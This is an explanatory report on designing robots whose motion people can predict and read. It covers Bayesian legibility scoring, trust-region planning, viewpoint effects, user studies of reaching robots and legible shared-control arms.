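# Designing predictable robots: legible behaviour, single-purpose machines, user education and adaptation to the individual

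## What it takes to predict a robot

Robots increasingly share spaces and tasks with people, who need some idea of what a nearby robot is trying to do and how it will move next. Designers can give them that idea through the robot's movements, the range of jobs it does, the teaching its users receive, or the adjustments it makes to each user. Most of the problem of prediction is present even in a simple task with two bottles standing close together on a table. A robot arm reaches towards them, and a person on the other side, who has to pick up whichever bottle the robot leaves, must decide which one that is before their hands meet.

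An observer is anyone who watches a robot and forms beliefs about it, such as a user, a co-worker or a passer-by. Most robots move without regard to observers. Their motion is functional, meaning that the planning software looks for a path that reaches the goal without hitting anything. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) accepted functional motion as ideal for a robot that works alone. They argued that it is incomplete for a robot working beside a person, because the person will draw conclusions from the motion whether or not anyone planned for that.

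### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan and Srinivasa based their definitions of predictability and legibility on two inferences, described by the psychologists Csibra and Gergely, that people make when they watch someone act. In goal-to-action inference, you know that a friend wants coffee, so you expect her to pour beans into the grinder. In action-to-goal inference, you see her pour the beans and conclude that she wants coffee. Predictability, which depends on the first inference, is how well a robot's behaviour matches what an observer who knows its goal expects. Legibility, which depends on the second, is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from its behaviour so far.

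If a person knows that a robot is reaching for the right-hand of two bottles, she expects its hand to travel straight there, and a straight reach is as predictable as possible. If she doesn't know the goal, she can learn almost nothing from the same reach until the hand has nearly arrived, because the straight paths to the two bottles lie very close together for most of their length. Swinging the arm out to the right first, away from the other bottle, would reveal the goal early, but nobody who already knew the goal would expect that movement. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for two adjacent targets, where a straight line is efficient but ambiguous and curving early makes the goal easier to read at some loss of efficiency.

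The conflict arises only because there are two bottles. With one bottle on the table, the expected motion has only one explanation, so a predictable reach is also legible. Dragan and Srinivasa think this is why roboticists had tended to assume that a robot that moves as expected will automatically make its intentions clear. They compare the two properties to styles of handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly for a reader, but a friend would expect to find your quick everyday scrawl in your diary.

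Researchers in automated planning, whose robots choose sequences of discrete actions, define predictability differently. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an observer's ability to foresee the rest of a behaviour after seeing its beginning, and uses a third term, explicability, for behaviour that fits expectations. By this definition, a robot that starts with several odd moves is still predictable if the rest of its behaviour is then easy to foresee. Research on robot motion has mostly kept Dragan and Srinivasa's two definitions, which also appear in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots that meet people in hallways.

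### What the observer already believes

Both inferences start from beliefs the observer holds before the robot moves. One of these is the goal set, the goals she thinks the robot might be pursuing. The designer sees two possible goals at the table, but the observer may not share this view.

Sreedharan and colleagues showed that people's interpretation of a robot's behaviour can depend heavily on which goals they consider possible. They showed online participants a picture of an office robot's route across a grid and asked what its goal was, naming coffee and mail as possibilities. One route went so far to one side that, under the movement rules participants had read, the robot could no longer reach the mail. If coffee and mail are the only possible goals, this almost proves that the goal is coffee. However, the instructions had also mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the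 picture included a plant and a rubbish bin. Of the 30 people who saw this route, 27 answered that the robot was going for neither the coffee nor the mail. Of the 31 who saw a more ordinary route, 28 answered correctly. The researchers propose adding a hypothesis to the model of the observer, roughly "I do not know what this robot is doing", which gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. Strange behaviour then makes that hypothesis more likely and all the named goals less likely.

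An observer also has a belief about how the robot will reach a goal. The observer assumes that the robot is trying to keep some quantity low, such as the length of its path. This quantity is called the expected cost, written C. The idea comes from the principle of rational action in psychology, which says that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. Experiments suggest that infants extend this expectation to robots. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the most predictable motion is the one with the lowest C among all those that reach the goal.

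Efficiency means different things to different people. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, would reach for one of two objects standing close together, and got five different answers. One person thought the hand would come round from the side because it was big enough to knock the other object over. Another also expected it from the side, but because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments with a corner between them. The fourth imagined a grasp from above, and the fifth thought the robot would push against the other object and use it as a prop. Five people are too few to show how common any of these expectations is, but their answers show that not everybody expects the robot to reach in a straight line.

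*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection to the cost function C. It points out that human expectations rarely take the form of an explicit cost, and that an observer need not rerun the robot's optimisation in her head to be surprised by the result. The paper favours estimating the motions people expect directly from motions they demonstrate or correct. C is best read as a modeller's summary of those expectations, useful to the extent that it fits them.

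An observer's working beliefs about what a robot can do, what it is trying to do and how it acts are called her mental model of the robot. *Humans vs. Robots*, a paper on how people use pointing gestures, adds that expectations about human partners do not necessarily carry over to robots. Many mental models of robots are wrong, which *Workshop on Mental Models of Robots* (HRI 2020) attributes to inexperience and the strong influence of a robot's appearance. The consequences it lists include misplaced trust, poor collaboration, and people accusing a robot of errors it has not made or ceasing to use it. The goal set and the expected cost are the parts of a mental model that a motion planner can most easily quantify.

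### Bayes' rule and the four strategies

Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer's guess with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Her belief in a goal, once she has seen part of a motion, is proportional to how likely that motion is given the goal, multiplied by her prior belief in the goal:

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here G is one of the goals in the goal set, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the motion so far, and P(G) is the prior, her belief before anything moved. Expected cost enters through the other factor, P(ξ | G), which is approximately proportional to exp(−waste). The model therefore treats a motion as exponentially less likely the more it wastes. The waste for a given goal is the cost of the motion so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from there, minus the lowest cost of a complete path from the start.

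Suppose the bottles are 10 centimetres apart and 50 centimetres ahead of the hand, C is path length in centimetres, and the observer initially thinks both bottles equally likely. The robot is reaching for the one on the right. After the first 10 centimetres of a straight reach, the hand has wasted no distance if the right-hand bottle is the goal and about a quarter of a centimetre if the left-hand one is, so she is 56 per cent sure of the right-hand bottle. Halfway there, she is still only 73 per cent sure. If the hand instead swings outwards, so that at the halfway point it is 10 centimetres to the right of the midline, it has wasted about 2 centimetres on a trip to the right-hand bottle but nearly 6 on a trip to the left-hand one, and she is 97 per cent sure. The percentages depend on how heavily she counts each wasted centimetre, but the swing makes her surer than the straight reach does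 whatever weight she uses, at least while she considers only these two goals.

The design strategies for predictable robots act on different parts of this rule. This report groups them by part to make them easier to explain. Dragan and Srinivasa supply the equation and several of the links, but they do not classify strategies by it.

Legible behaviour changes the motion ξ, as the outward swing did, and Dragan and Srinivasa turned the idea into a score that planning software can maximise. Giving a robot a single purpose changes the observer's prior instead. If she knows that the robot only fetches water, and the water is on the right, she might start out 90 per cent sure that it will reach right. The first 10 centimetres of the plain straight reach would then take her to 92 per cent, without the robot having to move any differently. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise note that a robot's perceived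 capability affects which goals an observer will attribute to it, and that the prior can express this.

User education changes C, the cost the observer expects the robot to minimise. Someone who expects the arm to come down from above will misjudge a straight reach until she has seen a few. Adaptation leaves her expectations unchanged and changes the robot's estimate of them. The planner needs an estimate of C to calculate a path, and if that estimate is wrong, the path it computes as the most predictable will surprise the observer. A robot might improve its estimate by learning from motions the observer demonstrates, and Dragan and Srinivasa expected this to complement user education.

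Lessons about a robot can correct a person's idea of what it can do, which changes both her prior over its goals and her expected cost. The rule also leaves out some context. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* allows in principle for the map, the robot's past behaviour and cues from the task, but its implemented model uses only the candidate goals and the cost. If an observer already knows the goal, the prior no longer matters, and predictability in the strict sense depends on whether the motion fits her expected cost. Giving a robot a single purpose therefore helps mainly by making its goal known, which is not enough on its own for her to predict the path its arm will take.

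### Why predictability matters

Sciutti, Mara and colleagues (2018) argue in *Humanizing Human-Robot Interaction* that prediction becomes difficult when robots and people have to respond to each other. A swivel arm that repeats one movement on an assembly line poses no such difficulty. Their example is a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a self-driving car. The car must work out from her posture and gestures that she means to cross, and it must also let her know whether it will stop. A designer could avoid having to signal this by making the car stop whenever a pedestrian is in view, but the car would then be much less efficient. Sciutti and colleagues therefore want robots to anticipate people and to give people the chance to anticipate what the robots will do.

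Predicting a robot matters for safety because a pedestrian who misjudges a car may step out at the wrong moment. It also helps people and robots coordinate. Sciutti and colleagues point to experiments in which they finished a joint task sooner when the person could tell early what the robot was about to do, even though the robot's own part took longer, because the person used the extra warning to start their own part.

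Sciutti and colleagues draw on older psychology in their argument about comfort. Most people dislike ambiguous and unpredictable events, and they prefer a warning signal when under physical threat. People who fear spiders also tend to feel that spiders move unpredictably. Sciutti and colleagues expect unpredictable robots to cause similar discomfort, and cite studies in which people felt more comfortable the better they could predict a robot's next action.

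Later evidence supports this only in part. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) had 61 people take part in a simulated rescue, some as casualties whom a robot carried and some as bystanders. Those who rated the robot as more predictable also scored higher on a safety index that the researchers had fitted to each person's own ratings, with correlations of 0.49 for bystanders and 0.54 for casualties. But ratings of calm and relaxation also rose with the index, and people may call a robot predictable because they feel at ease near it. An experiment that changes the robot's motion is a better test. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes one with the robot HERB, in which legible motion cut the time people needed to infer the goal by 33 per cent but did not make them feel any safer.

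### Predictable, safe and trustworthy

People can feel safe around a robot that isn't safe, and a robot can be predictable without being safe or making people feel safe. Pagliarani and colleagues separate these matters in a framework with three dimensions, and hold that a claim of trustworthiness needs evidence on all three. Safety means that physical risk stays within limits suited to the task and the person, and that the robot recovers safely when something goes wrong. Behavioural intelligibility combines predictability and legibility. Perceptual alignment means that people's beliefs about the robot's capabilities, reliability and role are accurate.

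Their measures show why intelligibility cannot stand in for safety. They score predictability by how probable the robot's whole path is in the eyes of someone who knows the goal. One of their measures for safety is a force margin:

$$\rho_F = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}}$$

F is the contact force and F_max is the most that the situation allows, so the margin is negative when the robot presses or strikes too hard. The margin does not include the observer's expectations. The force depends on the arm's speed and effective mass, the shape of the part that touches, any energy stored in springs or soft material, and how the controller reacts. An arm that sweeps along the same arc at the same speed every minute may be predictable to everyone in the room and still break a wrist. A slow, padded arm that changes direction for no visible reason is hard to predict but less likely to injure anyone.

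Predictability can make a collision less likely. Pagliarani and colleagues note that people who cannot tell what mode a robot is in may put a hand in the wrong place or enter its workspace at the wrong moment. Predictability does little to make a collision less severe when one happens, unless the person sees it coming and pulls back.

Trust is also distinct from predictability. Pagliarani and colleagues place trust in the person, where past experience, uncertainty and context influence it. They treat trustworthiness as a property of the robot, the extent to which its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, make the same distinction and use the term "justified trust" for confidence that the robot's actual abilities support. Confidence that exceeds those abilities is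 overtrust. Predictability can lead to either. If a robot drops every third cup in the same way, someone who has watched it for long enough can predict the drop and will rightly keep hold of the cup, but someone who has seen only its two smooth handovers will expect another and let go.

Pagliarani and colleagues analyse a humanoid with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. For safety, the designers have to set separate limits on contact force for patients, visitors and staff, and allow for pinched fingers, spills and falls. For intelligibility, the patient has to be able to tell where and when the handover will happen and whose turn it is to act, since an arm in mid-reach may not show whether it is about to offer the cup or set it down. For perceptual alignment, the designers compare the force the patient expects from the arm with the force it exerts, because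 soft arms look gentle even when they press hard.

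## Planning motion that reveals the robot's goal

The outward swing that revealed the robot's choice of bottle is what animators call exaggeration. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan stresses that she never coded exaggeration as a strategy. It emerged from the mathematics when the planner tried to raise its legibility score. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defined the score and tested it on people. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presented the planner a few months later, and the 2014 paper combined the two.

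### From expected cost to a legibility score

For the expected cost C, Dragan and Srinivasa used half the squared speed of the hand, added up over the whole movement. A straight reach at constant speed keeps that sum as low as possible. The predictability score of a path ξ follows directly:

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

The score lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks exponentially as the cost rises. It is useful for comparing two ways of making the same reach but not much use for comparing different reaches, because a long reach scores lower than a short one even if the arm takes the most direct path in both.

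Legibility takes more work, because the observer has seen only part of the path. Suppose the hand has left its start S and arrived at a point Q. To find how likely that beginning is for a robot heading to goal G, the model considers every path from S to G, gives each a weight of exp(−C), and works out what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin the way this one did. Adding up all those paths is rarely practical, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest path stand in for the whole sum. Put into Bayes' rule, this gives the observer's belief in each goal, with the waste written out in full:

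$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting from the start S to G, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The cost of the path so far is the same for every possible goal, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the observer in the model judges only by the hand's current position. If the hand looped twice round the table on its way to Q, she would be exactly as sure of the goal as if it had come straight there. A real person would probably wonder whether the robot was working properly, and this difference causes problems for the planner.

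For a worked example, path length in decimetres makes a simpler cost. The hand starts at (0, 0), with one bottle at (2, 10) and another at (−2, 10), so the bottles are 40 centimetres apart and a metre ahead. The observer thinks both equally likely, and the robot is going for the one on the right. Each bottle is 10.20 from the start. Halfway along the direct path, at (1, 5), the hand is 5.10 from the right-hand bottle and 5.83 from the left-hand one, so the probability of the right-hand bottle is

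$$\frac{e^{10.20-5.10}}{e^{10.20-5.10}+e^{10.20-5.83}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.73}} \approx 0.68$$

If the hand goes through (3, 5) instead, it is still 5.10 from the right-hand bottle at that point but 7.07 from the left-hand one, and the probability rises to 0.88. The detour makes the path 7 per cent longer (10.93 instead of 10.20) and cuts its predictability score by about half.

The unit of length determines how much weight the observer gives to wasted distance. If distance is measured in centimetres, she would be 99.9 per cent sure of the robot's goal by the middle of the straight path. Only experiments with people can settle which weight is right.

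The legibility score averages her belief in the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight f(t) is larger for early moments, because the goal is obvious by the end of a reach. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the reach, so the weight falls to zero at the end. For a hand moving at constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.62 and the path through (3, 5) scores about 0.72.

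### Bending the path, and when to stop

The planner begins with the most predictable path, stored as a list of waypoints, and improves it in small steps:

$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \frac{1}{\eta}\,M^{-1}\,\nabla\text{Legibility}$$

For each waypoint, the gradient ∇Legibility gives the direction in which a small shift would raise the score fastest. The number η keeps the steps small, and the matrix M spreads each shift over the neighbouring waypoints so that the path stays smooth. In the two-bottle scene, each step moves the waypoints to the right, so the path bulges a little more.

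The path needs to bulge more when the bottles are closer together. A shorter reach also requires a larger bulge, because the robot could still switch to the other bottle with little extra movement. The legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect if that is needed to distinguish the goals. Improving the path in small steps can also lead to one that no small change would improve, even though a better path exists.

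Each step requires V_G for every goal. With the squared-speed cost, V_G can be calculated from a formula, so Dragan and Srinivasa could plan for a whole arm in real time. A cost that includes obstacles generally has no such formula, and they left finding good approximations as an open problem.

They also found that, without some restriction, the path can become arbitrarily strange. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, moving further away from the wrong goal always raises the score. The worked example behaves similarly for a while: a path through (6, 5) is 39 per cent longer than the direct one, yet the model gives the intended bottle a probability of 0.95. The model doesn't penalise the strange path because the extra length counts equally against both bottles and cancels. The extra length could only favour a third explanation, such as a broken robot, which the model doesn't include.

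The remedy is a ceiling on the expected cost, C[ξ] ≤ β. Dragan and Srinivasa call the permitted paths a trust region, since they trust the legibility model only there. While the path's cost is below β, the planner steps as before. At the ceiling, it removes the part of each step that would increase the cost, and corrects any overshoot. In the example, a ceiling of 11 decimetres would allow the path through (3, 5) and rule out the one through (6, 5). The value of β has to come from watching how people react, since the equations don't supply it.

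### Testing the scores on people

To test whether people agree with the two scores, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a dot, HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. They cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't use gaze as a clue. Each reach had two versions, one with the higher predictability score and one with the higher legibility score. HERB's elbow, fingers and timing were the same in both. Its more legible reach scored 0.67 for legibility and the other scored 0.63, so the model predicted only a modest gain for HERB.

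Separate groups judged the two properties. For predictability, people imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched both versions and rated how well each matched it from 1 to 7. The predictable version scored 0.8 points higher on average. For legibility, each person watched one version and stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. The legible version averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have scored about 2.5.

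Both differences are statistically significant but small, since the choice of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in each measure. The legible version helped least when a human did the reaching. People watching it usually guessed correctly, but they waited longer before guessing. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that viewers have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity lowers their confidence.

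The prediction that viewers would find the straight reach more predictable failed for HERB. They found the curved reach at least as close to their expectations, and their drawings were a mixture of straight lines and curves like the legible path. The interviews help to explain this. Three of the five people interviewed about HERB expected the hand to come in from the right or to turn a corner there, and a cost that favours straight lines fits none of those expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that they had assumed the wrong C for HERB, and that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each observer, which means estimating C for that person.

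The curved reach still made HERB's goal clearer. One likely reason is that C doesn't need to be as accurate for observers to guess the goal as it does for them to recognise the path they expected. To guess the goal, they only need to think that a hand moving away from the left-hand bottle probably won't pick it up, and people who imagine very different reaches can agree about that.

### How much exaggeration people tolerate

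In their second study, Dragan and Srinivasa used the dot again and planned seven paths for it, one straight and six with a ceiling β that doubled at each step from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses after discarding any that were incomplete or came from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they recognised the goal. The choice of path now accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores. Every path with β of 20 or more was clearly more legible than the straight one, and the path with β = 40 was the most legible.

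The researchers had expected the scores to fall again once the path became too odd, but they did not fall significantly. The timing of the answers suggested a problem with the measure. At the highest ceiling, people either named the goal very early, as the dot veered off to the right, or waited until it arrived. Because they could stop the video at any time, the score was a poor measure of what a person would infer from the middle of the path.

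The researchers showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal, rate their confidence, and rate how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, counted as negative when the guess was wrong, was higher for the β = 40 path than for the straight path or the β = 320 path. People who saw the β = 320 path also believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The model does not include this explanation, which most people chose for the office robot's odd route.

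The value 40 applies only to this scene, because it is a sum of squared speeds for one particular layout. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest setting β according to how ambiguous the scene is, or learning it from the user. Based on their result for the human reacher, they think human motion needs a lower ceiling than the dot's, and the same may be true of robots with very humanlike arms.

### More objects on the table

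Both studies used two possible goals, and the viewers knew what they were. If the worked example had a third bottle at (6, 10), the outward swing would mislead viewers, because the point (3, 5) lies on the straight line from the start to that bottle.

| Halfway point | Path length (dm) | Probability of the true goal, two bottles | Probability of the true goal, three bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), direct | 10.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
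| (3, 5) | 10.9 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| (6, 5) | 14.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that when a goal has other possible goals on both sides, the most legible path to it is the predictable one. Their planner can therefore handle extra bottles as long as its goal set includes them. If the goal set contains two bottles and the observer sees three, the planner will aim the hand at the wrong one for the first half of the reach.

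In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues tested how quickly people could tell what a real robot was reaching for on a crowded table. Thirty people sat close to a two-armed Baxter robot with a row of 15 cups in front of it, ten of which served as targets. Across 150 reaches of eight seconds each, they turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was going for. People settled on the right cup fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the target all the way. An exaggerated curve with the same pointing hand came second. The path that changed the joint angles least, a common choice in motion planning, was the slowest to read, at least early in the reach.

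With the pointing hand, the difference between the straight and curved paths was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that the curve didn't help than that it did harm. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the number of targets. They had also designed the curve to look like a legible path instead of computing it from the legibility score with all ten goals, so their result is stronger evidence against exaggeration as a rule of thumb than against the score. People took significantly longer to settle on the cup when the hand followed the same straight path but pointed at the floor.

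Clutter also makes it harder for a robot to reveal its goal. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested two planners on Baxter robots facing either five objects in a row or twenty in a jumble. The arm stopped partway, and 40 participants ranked the objects it might be reaching for. One planner keeps the hand high until it is over the target, then lowers it. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, had compared ten scoring rules, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, with human guesses, and the rule this planner uses did best. The other planner was new, and computed a path as if the target pulled on the hand and every other object pushed it away.

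With five objects, the planners did not differ significantly. With twenty, people guessed much less accurately with both planners, but the new one did better. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable when people have four times as many objects to choose from. The bigger problem is that results on the tidy table did not predict which planner would do better on the cluttered one, and nearly all earlier comparisons used tidy scenes. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues say they have conclusively shown that solutions for simple scenes do not extend to cluttered ones, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two layouts and two planners. When asked what would help, many participants wanted smoother motion and straight lines, and some disliked the hovering.

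### Where the observer is standing

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that the original definition of legible motion assumes the observer knows the robot's trajectory. In practice, she sees it from one place. If she is beside the robot, a swing to the right moves it towards or away from her, so she may hardly notice the swing.

In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa corrected for this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees and calculating C in that image, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. From the side, the more distant bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner exaggerates the motion upwards instead of to the right, at the same real cost. This path suits a person sitting at the side but would be less legible to someone with a full view of the robot's position.

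The same paper deals with objects that block the view. While the hand is out of sight, the observer can estimate its position only from the time that has passed. Nothing the hand does there can affect her guess, so the legibility gradient is zero, and the planner exaggerates the motion only where she can see it. In one test, a dot passed behind a screen with a small window in it, and the planner steered the dot past the window. Across 94 usable responses, people who saw this path did better than those who saw a path planned as if the screen were not there. The two groups differed most at the second of three pauses. They did about equally well once the dot had come out from behind the screen, which fits the assumption that people judge by the hand's present position. This is a weak test of that assumption, though, because neither group had seen the dot do anything very odd.

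With the screen gone and the dot seen from the side, 196 responses again favoured the path planned for the viewpoint. Both groups did worse towards the end, when the dot came down to its goal and several people thought it was changing goals. In a last test, with a simulated robot arm seen from two angles, planning for the viewpoint raised the share of correct guesses from 20 to 44 per cent. If there were two candidate goals, as there were with the dot, the original path misled people and the corrected one left them guessing no better than chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that the arm's motion may not be enough from some angles, and propose adding movements of the head and torso. They also point out that people in a real room have other cues to depth, so the problem may be less severe than on a display.

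### Do people exaggerate, and does it help?

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, studied how people move when they want someone to read their movements. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles 5 centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table was busy with his laptop. In the other, he watched, and participants had to make their choice as clear as possible through movement alone. When he watched, their reaches took 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and they opened their hands fully earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the more distant bottle from above.

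Hardly any participants noticeably swung their arm out. Some may have exaggerated slightly, because the video could not show deviations of a centimetre or two. But two people in a pilot test, who already knew about the work, made reaches very similar to the legible paths in robotics.

The researchers then programmed a simulated arm with these four cues (a slower reach, an earlier opening of the hand, a different grip and an exaggerated path) in every combination. Thirty people watched 96 videos each and stopped each one when they felt sure of the target. Their score was the fraction of the video that had played before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. The plain reach averaged 0.533. Exaggeration alone was worse, at 0.629, but exaggeration with a change of grip was better, at 0.493, and all four cues together were best, at 0.444.

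This seems to conflict with the earlier videos of the dot and HERB, in which a similar swing helped. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that the flat video gave a poor sense of depth and that they had tried only one direction of exaggeration. In two of the three layouts, one bottle stood diagonally or directly in front of the other, so viewers had to judge depth to tell the goals apart. The sideways swing itself should have been easy to see, because the camera faced the robot across the table. The researchers had also modelled the swing on one participant's reach instead of computing it for the scene. Their experiment shows that a badly chosen exaggeration can be worse than none, but a well-chosen one could still help.

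No single style of motion has been best in every comparison. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues report a series of experiments in which how the methods compared depended on the design of the arm and the measure of success. Kebüde and colleagues read that work as showing that straight motion can be as expressive as legible motion, depending on how humanlike the robot is. Where a detour is undesirable or the table is crowded, pointing the hand at its target is probably a safer first choice than a curved path.

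### A planner with adjustable legibility

If the right amount of exaggeration depends on the arm, the table and the viewer, a planner should be able to vary it. Adjusting the ceiling β already allows this between the straight path and the most legible one. Shi and colleagues extended the range with a planner called the Legibility Modulator, which takes a setting between −1 (as ambiguous as possible) and 1 (as legible as possible). They suggest high settings for cooperation, settings that favour efficiency when time is short, and low settings for misleading an adversary. Extra legibility takes time. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a person and a robot jointly control a movement, legible motion reduced the person's effort by 27 per cent but made the task take 12 per cent longer.

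The Legibility Modulator consists of two diffusion models, which produce realistic examples by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. To train them, Shi and colleagues generated smooth curves to each target and selected a set that bulged in many places. They scored each curve for legibility, again giving extra weight to the early part, then ranked the curves and spread the ranks evenly between −1 and 1. One model learned to draw a rough path for any requested value on this scale, and the other learned to turn a path into arm movements.

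Their legibility score treats each goal as the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of likely hand positions, and is based on which cloud best fits the hand's current position. This is easy to compute, but unlike Dragan and Srinivasa's score, it leaves out the expected cost C, so it doesn't account for what the observer considers efficient. Shi and colleagues describe the setting 0 as the most predictable motion, but 0 is only the middle of a ranking, and the curve there may not be the one people expect.

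In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, first in a flat scene and then with a three-dimensional arm, the planner reached its target every time. At a setting of 1 it was about as legible as an earlier diffusion planner designed for maximum legibility, and its score changed smoothly with the setting. These legibility scores were calculated, and no people watched the motion. People may well read the motion differently at the highest settings. In the study of the ceiling β, the calculated score kept rising after viewers had begun to doubt that the dot was heading for either goal. Videos and simulations also cannot establish whether clearer motion helps someone working beside the robot. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, tested this in a shared physical task.

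## How legible motion affects people who work or walk beside the robot

Unlike someone watching a video of a robot, a person working with one has to act on her guess about its goal, and a late or wrong guess slows her down. Dragan and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with the robot HERB. For each order, the robot fetched a coloured cup while the person gathered the ingredients for that colour from matching bins, and both put their items on a tray.

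Each round had four orders. People knew the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they had to work out the colour only for the first and third orders. The first was easy because the front cups stood well apart. The third was harder, and so a better test, because the back cups were further from the robot and closer together.

After a practice round, each participant did one round each with functional, predictable and legible motion. All the reaches took the same time, so no type of motion had an advantage in speed. The functional paths came from a planner that tries random arm positions until it finds a way through, and gives a different path each time. The researchers generated a few of these paths and used the least legible, so their results may show functional motion doing more harm than it usually does.

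### Guessing sooner, finishing at about the same time

The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the start of the robot's reach until the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion. On the third order, it took 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were quicker with legible motion. The two did equally well on the easy first order.

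Most of the 18 participants also finished the third order sooner with legible motion, but the average difference in total time was not statistically significant. Video recordings suggested this was because some people guessed the cup early and began gathering ingredients, but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Each person had only one ambiguous order with each type of motion, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped checking with practice.

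People rated functional motion lower than legible or predictable motion on every scale, including fluency, trust and comfort. Legible motion tended to score a little above predictable motion, most of all on fluency, but none of those differences was significant. When people had to choose which version was fastest, which was easiest and which they liked most, legible motion clearly came out ahead, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall.

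People worked while the functional arm was still twisting about, although Dragan and colleagues had expected them to keep still until it stopped. They complained more about the difficulty of coordinating with it than about danger. The researchers suspect that the laboratory setting made people trust the robot too much.

The ratings of predictability rose and fell almost in step with the ratings of legibility (a correlation of 0.91). Some people called the legible reach "direct" or "efficient" and complained that the straight one had first headed for the wrong cup. In an online follow-up, 16 people pictured the motion they expected before they saw either version, and they chose the predictable one about 70 per cent of the time. People who have just done a joint task seem to remember whatever motion helped them as the motion they expected, so ratings of predictability collected after a task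 are weak evidence that people could have predicted the robot's path.

One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order every round. By his last round, which used functional motion, he knew the colour almost at once. In terms of Bayes' rule, his prior had become so strong that even a misleading path did not slow him down.

### When the robot has to guess the person's goal

In shared control, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot tries to infer her goal and help her reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes such a system for people with motor impairments. Suppose the user wants a tissue that lies near a cup. The robot infers this correctly and heads straight for the tissue, but the same movement could lead to the cup. She can't tell which object the robot is heading for, so she keeps steering when she could let go. If it is heading for the cup, she won't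 find out until the arm is well on its way.

The proposed remedy is for the arm to move in a way that reveals the inferred goal. At each moment the robot compares a range of possible movements and picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = w\left[\log P(a \mid \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} P(a \mid \theta)\right] + Q(a)$$

Here θ* is the goal the robot considers most likely, P(a | θ) is how likely a person heading for goal θ would be to make movement a, and Q(a) is higher the closer the movement brings the arm to θ*. The term in square brackets is large when someone who wants the tissue would be likely to make the movement and someone who wants anything else would be unlikely to. The weight w sets how much this term counts, and w is 0 in ordinary assistance. Unlike Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, this score is calculated from the next movement alone,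 so it still works when the user changes direction.

The robot then blends its chosen movement with the user's. The weight given to her command starts at 60 per cent and falls to as little as 20 per cent as the robot's confidence rises and the arm nears the goal. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot finishes the movement alone.

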